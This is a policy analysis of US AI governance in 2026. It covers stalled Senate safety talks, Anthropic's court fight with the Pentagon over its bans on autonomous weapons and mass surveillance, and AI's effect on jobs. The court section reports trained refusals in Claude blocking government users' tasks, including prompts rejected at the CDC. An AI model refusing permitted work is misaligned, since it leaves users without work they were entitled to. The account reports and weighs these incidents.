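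Anthropic's leaked bill would have required the department to go to court each time it wanted to block a model. This supports the second part of this account, so the company very probably held the position that the sources described. But it doesn't show that the company's objection caused the delay. Senators and their aides had several disagreements among themselves, and they may prefer to blame a company for them.

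Cruz had canceled a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The talks resumed in early September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Gold reported then that the senators might introduce their bill within a week, and that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished text. OpenAI's Lehane asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

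The draft was fairly strict at that stage. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers would have had a legal obligation, called a duty of care, to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. Senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

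The September draft includes a power to block models, so Anthropic probably had not already forced the senators to abandon one. The company may have changed how the power worked, for example by adding the right to go to court, but only the earlier drafts could show that.

Several other disputes were enough to stall the bill. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns on September 9. Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the argument over how far to go pointed to "a rocky road ahead". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. For Thune and Cruz, a strong bill meant a conflict with a president of their own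 party.

The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Democrat will chair his committee after January 3.

Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on November 20 that Democrats were already debating how to set AI rules soon after taking over in the next Congress. The day before, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had written to Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen about the contest for majority leader. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and asked the next leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day, including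 support for third-party evaluation. He also suggested a special committee on AI. Anthropic also wants third-party evaluation, but so do the safety groups that attacked its bill, so the overlap is not evidence of who persuaded Hickenlooper.

### Evidence that would show influence

Dated drafts of a bill would help most in showing whether a company changed it. Suppose the Senate negotiators' draft had a clause that gave the Commerce Department a lasting power to stop models, and they received Anthropic's objection on a Monday and deleted the clause on Wednesday. That would be strong evidence of Anthropic's effect if nobody else had objected, but much weaker evidence if Cantwell or the White House had objected the same week.

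The people who made a change can also explain why they made it, as Wiener did with SB 1047. Their accounts are more convincing when they have nothing to gain or are under oath. Emails from the time are better evidence than recollections, because officials tend to remember having been persuaded by the merits.

Researchers also need to count the requests that failed. Listing only the clauses that companies managed to remove would overstate their influence, just as a super PAC would overstate its own by counting only safe seats. Companies sought a moratorium on state laws and a pause in Europe's rules for general-purpose models, and got neither. A fair count would include all the requests a company made on a bill and compare them with requests from other groups, since legislators sometimes accept a change that nearly everyone wants.

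Super PACs tend to support candidates who already agree with them, so a vote in their favor from a candidate they supported is weak evidence that campaign money influenced it. Stronger evidence would be a lawmaker who changed position after a super PAC network entered the race, while similar lawmakers in other races did not.

Most of this evidence is private. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, and states protect many of their legislators' drafts and messages from disclosure. From January, Democratic committee chairs could subpoena AI companies for the bill text and comments they sent to Congress. The chairs would risk some embarrassment, because the companies' files will also contain the replies from Democratic offices.

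## Warfare: are limits set by contract or by law?

No American statute forbids a weapon that picks and attacks targets without a person's approval. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has an internal policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, but can rewrite it. When the military buys an AI model, the only limit that officials cannot change on their own may therefore be in the supplier's usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what the customer may not do with the product. If that policy forbids autonomous killing, a commander who uses the model that way breaches the contract without breaking any law.

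Limits on surveillance can also depend on the contract. Federal law restricts wiretaps and searches of Americans, but agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine millions of those records into profiles of everyone in a city. A contract that bans mass surveillance would forbid this, but one that permits "all lawful uses" might not.

Rules made this way are fragile because each covers one company's product and the company can drop it. In 2018, after employees protested, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in February 2025.

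### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top secret work. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for the military to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

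That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

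In January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. The Defense Department took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the operation. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

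### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude or be designated a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to fill defense orders. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that the company is essential to it.

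Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

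Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two statutes. The designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

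### Two statutes and two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it, 2 to 1, on September 25.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which grew out of a 2010 defense measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
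| Government actions under review | Designation, Trump's ban across all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

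Under Section 3252, Lin asked whether an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic.

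The 2018 statute is broader. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. They gave "manipulate" its ordinary dictionary sense, to skillfully arrange, operate or control. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains it to refuse a task, whatever its motive. An installed model stays the same, but this did not help Anthropic because the military needs new versions and Anthropic shapes each of them. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

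The two courts also described Claude's restrictions differently. Lin called the usage policy for military work a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The D.C. Circuit pointed to restrictions trained into the model, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Both descriptions can be true, because a trained refusal is separate from the contract and, unlike a contract clause, could stop a system in the middle of a battle.

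Lin's order describes one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The rejections inconvenienced the agency, but they are weak evidence about the separate models that Anthropic supplies for national security work.

The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons other than the different statutes. One reason is that Lin also reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts and the ban on unrelated business, which look much more like punishment than a decision to remove one product does. She also required the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet.

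Michael's memorandum contains evidence for both conclusions. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the trouble began only when it refused the contract term. But Michael listed the company's criticism in the press among his reasons for the security finding, which is strong evidence that the criticism mattered. Lin's account of the motives is therefore more convincing, even if the majority is right about the scope of the 2018 law.

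Anthropic remains shut out of the department's systems and of contractors' work for the department. Because Lin blocked the wider bans, civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it for work unrelated to the department. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

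### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it should have a similar meaning. She also relied on the law's legislative history, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

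Henderson also considered the company that would replace Anthropic. If the department disliked one of that company's restrictions, the company would have to give in or risk the same designation. This worry is realistic because the majority's reading covers any supplier that trains a model to refuse something.

The statute allows the secretary to exclude a supplier only after finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. This safeguard may not protect the next company much, because the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude. Lin, who applied a similar requirement in Section 3252, found nothing in the government's records about what less intrusive measures it had considered.

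On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

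Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few requests for full-court review. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing.

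### Should officials or suppliers decide?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary and cut the department's budget, but the public did not elect Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this case for the government, arguing that officials who answer to the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm. According to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), Katsas similarly wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

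In the most worrying example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond. The problem would grow if every company whose software goes into a missile defense system had its own list of forbidden uses, because a commander would have to comply with all of them.

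This is a good argument for not buying Claude, but a weaker one for declaring Anthropic a threat to national security, because the department could have let the contract end and hired someone else. Anthropic did not dispute the department's right to do so. The department can reply that Claude was also inside products it bought from contractors, so canceling one contract would not have removed it. But it could have required those contractors not to use Claude.

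The appeal to elected officials is also incomplete. Congress had not voted on either disputed use, so in practice the decision belonged to one department, which also writes the directive that limits it.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. We would expect an engine maker to warn the air force that its engine fails above a certain altitude, and to refuse to certify it for higher flights. Amodei described both limits as the result of what Anthropic had learned about its models' failures.

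The engine comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how often Claude makes mistakes, but it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. Its objection to surveillance is partly moral. A company can refuse to sell for moral reasons, but that doesn't give it a better claim than Congress to set the rule for everyone. The comparison also implies that Anthropic would have to reconsider its limit on weapons if Claude became reliable enough.

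Refusals become more troubling when few companies can supply the technology. If all the leading developers refused the same uses, they would be making national policy without a vote, and agreeing to refuse together could violate antitrust law unless Congress exempted them. That was not the situation in February 2026. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". If so, Anthropic had no real veto over military operations, and the department had less reason to treat the company's refusal as an emergency.

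### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The contract terms OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They prohibit using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters, and involve employees with security clearances.

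| | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful |
| OpenAI's terms | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | No intentional surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |

OpenAI's clause on weapons mostly turns existing policy into a contractual promise. That policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase without a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). OpenAI says its contract preserves the rules as they stood at signing, even if the department later relaxes them. If a court agreed, the clause would still hold the department to the earlier rules.

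In a leaked memorandum described in Lin's order, Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor on the day it took over his customer, so his opinion is not neutral. But OpenAI's filters do make the D.C. Circuit's reasoning look odd, because they can also block a military user's request and so would count as "manipulation" under the majority's definition. The practical difference is that the department accepted OpenAI's terms.

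Before Anthropic's deadline, xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use". Google reached a similar classified agreement in April, according to The Information. The agreement reportedly discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Hegseth's January order left suppliers little room to ask for stricter limits.

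Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. TechNet and other trade associations, whose members worried that the department could do the same to them, also filed in its support. Contract limits depend on this kind of solidarity, because the department has little reason to accept any restriction if it can always find a more willing supplier.

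### What the Senate committee proposed

A statute would apply to every supplier, and the department could not bargain it away. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. House leaders had tried to add preemption to this annual bill the year before. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

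The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and define it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to test weapons in realistic conditions and record failures and near misses, although its budget request would cut its main testing office by two-thirds.

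The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from choosing nuclear targets as well, but the draft would not do so.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed language to the defense bill requiring "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress.

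Trump wants to loosen the current policy, Directive 3000.09. On June 5, he told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. If Kelly's Senate provisions became law, a new directive could not remove the human controls they require.

But the provisions are weaker than Anthropic's terms on both disputed uses. They permit lethal autonomous weapons that meet the new requirements, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. They are also less specific about domestic surveillance than other proposals by Democratic senators. Anthropic would have forbidden both uses of its own product, while the committee would regulate autonomous weapons regardless of who supplied the AI.

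Committee approval does not guarantee that any of this will reach the final law. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Anything Congress drops could return in 2027, when Democrats will control both armed services committees and write the next defense bill.

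### Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military was still allowed to use Claude during the phase-out, and did so on the first day of the war. The military also used Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence and identifying targets, which reportedly ran Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

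One missile hit a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed, while O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report 175 deaths in all, most of them young girls. The strike and the deaths are not in doubt, but the cause is still disputed.

Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argues that Maven relied on old information. The school had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound until 2016 at the latest, and he says nobody had updated the database. Press reports citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

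Claude's role is even less certain. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe its involvement in the school strike as speculation. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any, and that a human makes the final decision.

If a person did approve the strike, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare probably did not apply. The ban covers a weapon that attacks on its own, but not an officer who approves a machine's suggestion too quickly or based on old data. Anthropic also cannot see what the military asks Claude, so it would struggle to detect a breach of its terms. The Senate committee's requirement to record how a system selects targets would help more, because investigators could trace an error after a strike, although the requirement alone would not make anyone check the address beforehand.

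### The UN agrees to start drafting

An American statute would not bind other armies. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

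The decision is an advance, because the governments had previously agreed only to keep talking. But the conference works by consensus, so a single country can block the final text. Even a binding treaty would apply only to countries that joined it, and they would need time to ratify it after drafting ends in late 2028.

DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the United States wants a new command for drones and other autonomous systems to begin operating by October 1, 2027, more than a year before the UN experts are due to finish their text.

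## Employment: who decides what is owed to displaced workers?

A customer service worker whose employer replaces her with a chatbot has no contract with the chatbot's developer, and no American law requires the developer to pay her. Her employer may owe her advance notice, and in most states unemployment insurance will replace part of her wage for up to 26 weeks. Congress and the states can change these rules, and AI companies influence their decisions by forecasting job losses, publishing data that researchers use to measure the losses, and proposing remedies.

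### What Amodei has forecast

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay. The one-year mark of the original forecast has passed without losses on that scale, but the five-year mark, May 2030, is more than three years away.

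Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* notes that in March 2025 Amodei also predicted AI might handle almost all coding tasks within a year. Even if such a forecast is right, we cannot infer from it how many programmers will have jobs. If software becomes much cheaper to write, customers may order so much more of it that employers keep the programmers they have.

When an AI company's chief executive predicts that AI will replace workers on a mass scale, he is advertising to employers who want to cut their payroll, but he is also inviting taxes and regulation, so self-interest alone does not explain the warnings. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted to give policymakers time to prepare, according to *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026).

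Goldman Sachs economists have a milder forecast, reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They think most of the layoffs will probably not come until a recession, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns.

### What the job figures show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, far below the range Amodei gave. But employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. The unemployment rate also leaves out most people who have stopped looking for work, such as graduates who give up and go back to university.

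Goldman's economists count layoffs more directly. They found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They count a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all the counted layoffs were in the United States, they would be about 0.3 percent of the total.

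The count can overstate AI's effect because companies choose which reason to give for layoffs. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing. Others cut staff to pay for AI equipment, whether or not AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, also tracks layoffs, said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI even where AI was not taking over the work.

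Challenger's figures show how unstable counts of job cuts attributed to AI are. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97 percent. A few large announcements or a change in what companies wanted to say in public would explain the drop better than a decline in AI's abilities.

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, also warns against attributing all these layoffs to automation, citing a study in which workers who used AI worked 90 minutes longer a day. But longer hours are weak evidence against job losses, since the remaining staff may be doing their former colleagues' work.

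The count can also understate AI's effect because it misses companies that stop hiring or let teams shrink as people leave. Employers may also keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to say on layoff notices whether automation was a cause, and in the first months none said yes. Goldman's own model, which does not depend on what companies say, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

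AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can work as electricians without years of training.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of harm concerns people whom employers never hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

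Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be had it kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent.

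The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, so Goldman's layoff count would miss nearly all of it. Existing protections also do little for graduates who never get a first job, because they receive no layoff notice and usually do not qualify for unemployment insurance.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in their summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when the researchers leave out technology firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in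 the United States and Britain. AI is therefore a likely contributor, though nobody can say how much of the gap it explains.

Older workers may still suffer more once they lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the ADP findings because employers can keep most experienced staff while the few they dismiss struggle.

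### Companies' data in independent research

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues are independent academics, but their main measures of exposure to AI come from AI companies. For one, a team that included OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to help rate how much AI could speed up the tasks in each occupation. The other comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use Claude for and labels each use as replacing or assisting a person's work.

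The second measure supports one of the study's most important findings, that young workers fared worse where people use AI mainly to replace human work. Anthropic cited an earlier version of the study in its policy proposals. Nothing suggests that the company slanted the data, and the general pattern holds with several other measures of exposure to AI. But Claude's users are not a random sample of workers, and the data release used for the main results covers only Anthropic's consumer product. Anthropic says that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story".

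### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published on April 6, 2026, includes a national wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of the gains from AI, and a shift in taxes from wages toward capital and AI profits. It also includes benefits that follow workers between employers, and aid that expands automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. Employers would be encouraged to turn savings from AI into higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours, and workers would get a formal say in how employers use AI.

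OpenAI did not say how large the wealth fund should be, who would pay into it or what threshold would trigger the extra aid. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman later met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan, its *Economic Policy Framework*, in June. It ties the response to the unemployment rate:

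| Unemployment | Anthropic's main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults; temporary top-up pay for people who take a lower-paid job; training grants; tax credits for companies that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; aid to hard-hit industries; payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or cannot find a first job |
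| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possible basic income or public wealth funds; possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic would also support regulation to slow the pace at which companies replace workers, as long as it applied to every company. This is a significant concession because Anthropic sells AI that can replace workers.

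The plan is least specific about severe unemployment, when workers would need it most. Amodei has warned of unemployment as high as 20 percent by 2030, but Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the most severe case. It says it will pay its "fair share" of taxes without defining that share. The plan also offers little now to the young people in the ADP study, because payments to those who cannot find a first job would begin only when unemployment reaches around 10 percent.

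Anthropic has an interest in the design of the investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. Each child born from 2025 through 2028 gets an account with $1,000, which can hold only index funds. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it wants more people to qualify and the accounts to be able to hold stakes in AI companies. Account holders would then share in AI profits, but they would also have a reason to oppose rules that reduce those profits. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* makes a similar point more favorably, saying that accounts would let the typical voter benefit from AI as a stakeholder.

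Anthropic has also promised its own money through a Public Benefit Fund, announced on October 18, which would hold 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline, so three such steps would bring the total to 11 percent. The company says the fund might give money directly to groups of people, such as workers hurt by AI. The shares will not be used for lobbying or political donations.

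The fund could become very large, but Anthropic owns it and the company's board decides whether it grows. A displaced worker would have no right to a payment and could not appeal a refusal. A tax that raised the same amount would leave those decisions to elected officials, who could also spend the money on something else.

### What legislators have proposed and passed

Few of the measures that legislators have considered would pay displaced workers. Most would collect information or limit how employers use AI.

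| Subject | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff reports | Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner: large employers report AI-related layoffs, hiring and unfilled jobs every quarter | Introduced November 2025; lapses January 3 unless Congress passes it |
| Layoff notices | Great American AI Act draft: employers state AI's part in a mass layoff | Discussion draft |
| Layoff notices | New York's question about automation | In use since March 2025 |
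| Hiring and dismissal | Illinois ban on employers' use of AI that discriminates | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Hiring and promotion | New York City's yearly bias audits of automated screening tools | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Dismissal | California's SB 7: no firing or discipline by software alone | Vetoed October 2025 |
| Retraining | Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act: federal training money, whatever the cause of the job loss | In force since 2015 |
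| Taxes | Sanders's proposed tax on companies that automate jobs | Proposed October 2025 |

Anthropic's position on reporting is close to the Hawley–Warner bill. The company wants AI developers, including itself, and other firms to be required to report how they deploy AI and how this affects workers. On hiring and dismissal, OpenAI's proposal for a worker "voice" is milder than a ban, because an employer could listen to its staff and then automate anyway. Business groups opposed SB 7, and Governor Newsom said its notice requirements were too broad.

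On taxes, both companies have moved toward ideas that some politicians support. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists direct taxes on AI use and public wealth funds among the remedies that officials, candidates, scholars and business figures have championed. The present tax system favors automation because employers pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most wages and none on software subscriptions. A tax on AI use would narrow that difference, but it would also raise the price of uses that help workers without replacing anyone.

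The workforce part of the Great American AI Act, a U.S. House of Representatives draft, is the most detailed federal proposal. Since 1988, federal law has required employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which generally means at least 50 people at one site. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, the draft would require the employer to say so in the notice, describe the AI, give a good-faith estimate of the percentage of job losses it caused, and list any retraining the employer had offered.

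This would produce better information than New York's checkbox, but the same employers would fill in the form. A company that cut 40 people at each of ten offices would usually not have to give notice, nor would one that stopped hiring graduates.

The draft would also have the Labor Department collect data from AI companies, but only from those that volunteer. The department would have to keep the data confidential, and officials could not use it to enforce regulations. Anthropic, by contrast, has called for mandatory reporting. The draft would add questions about AI to federal surveys. It would also pay for forecasts of employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. Officials would later have to publish how accurate the forecasts were, which no company has to do for its own predictions.

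These provisions would give the Labor Department $1 million to study how a program of "rapid" assistance for displaced workers might work, and two years to publish the results. They would not provide payments to any displaced workers. Anthropic's research fund on the economic effects of AI is 200 times as large as the department's study budget. Anthropic lists income support for displaced workers among the fund's priorities, so when Congress decides what to pay them, much of the evidence may come from research that an AI company funded.

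*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the whole draft within hours of its release. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, left out the workforce provisions, so the new Congress will have to start again on them.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

People who want to wait can point out that unemployment is 4.0 percent, and that employment continued and real wages rose after earlier technologies arrived. They can also point to the waste in a tax credit for keeping staff, which would pay many companies to keep people they never intended to dismiss. Anthropic concedes that such credits can also keep unproductive firms in business. If high interest rates or a glut of graduates caused most of the gap among young workers, a program aimed at AI would help the wrong people.

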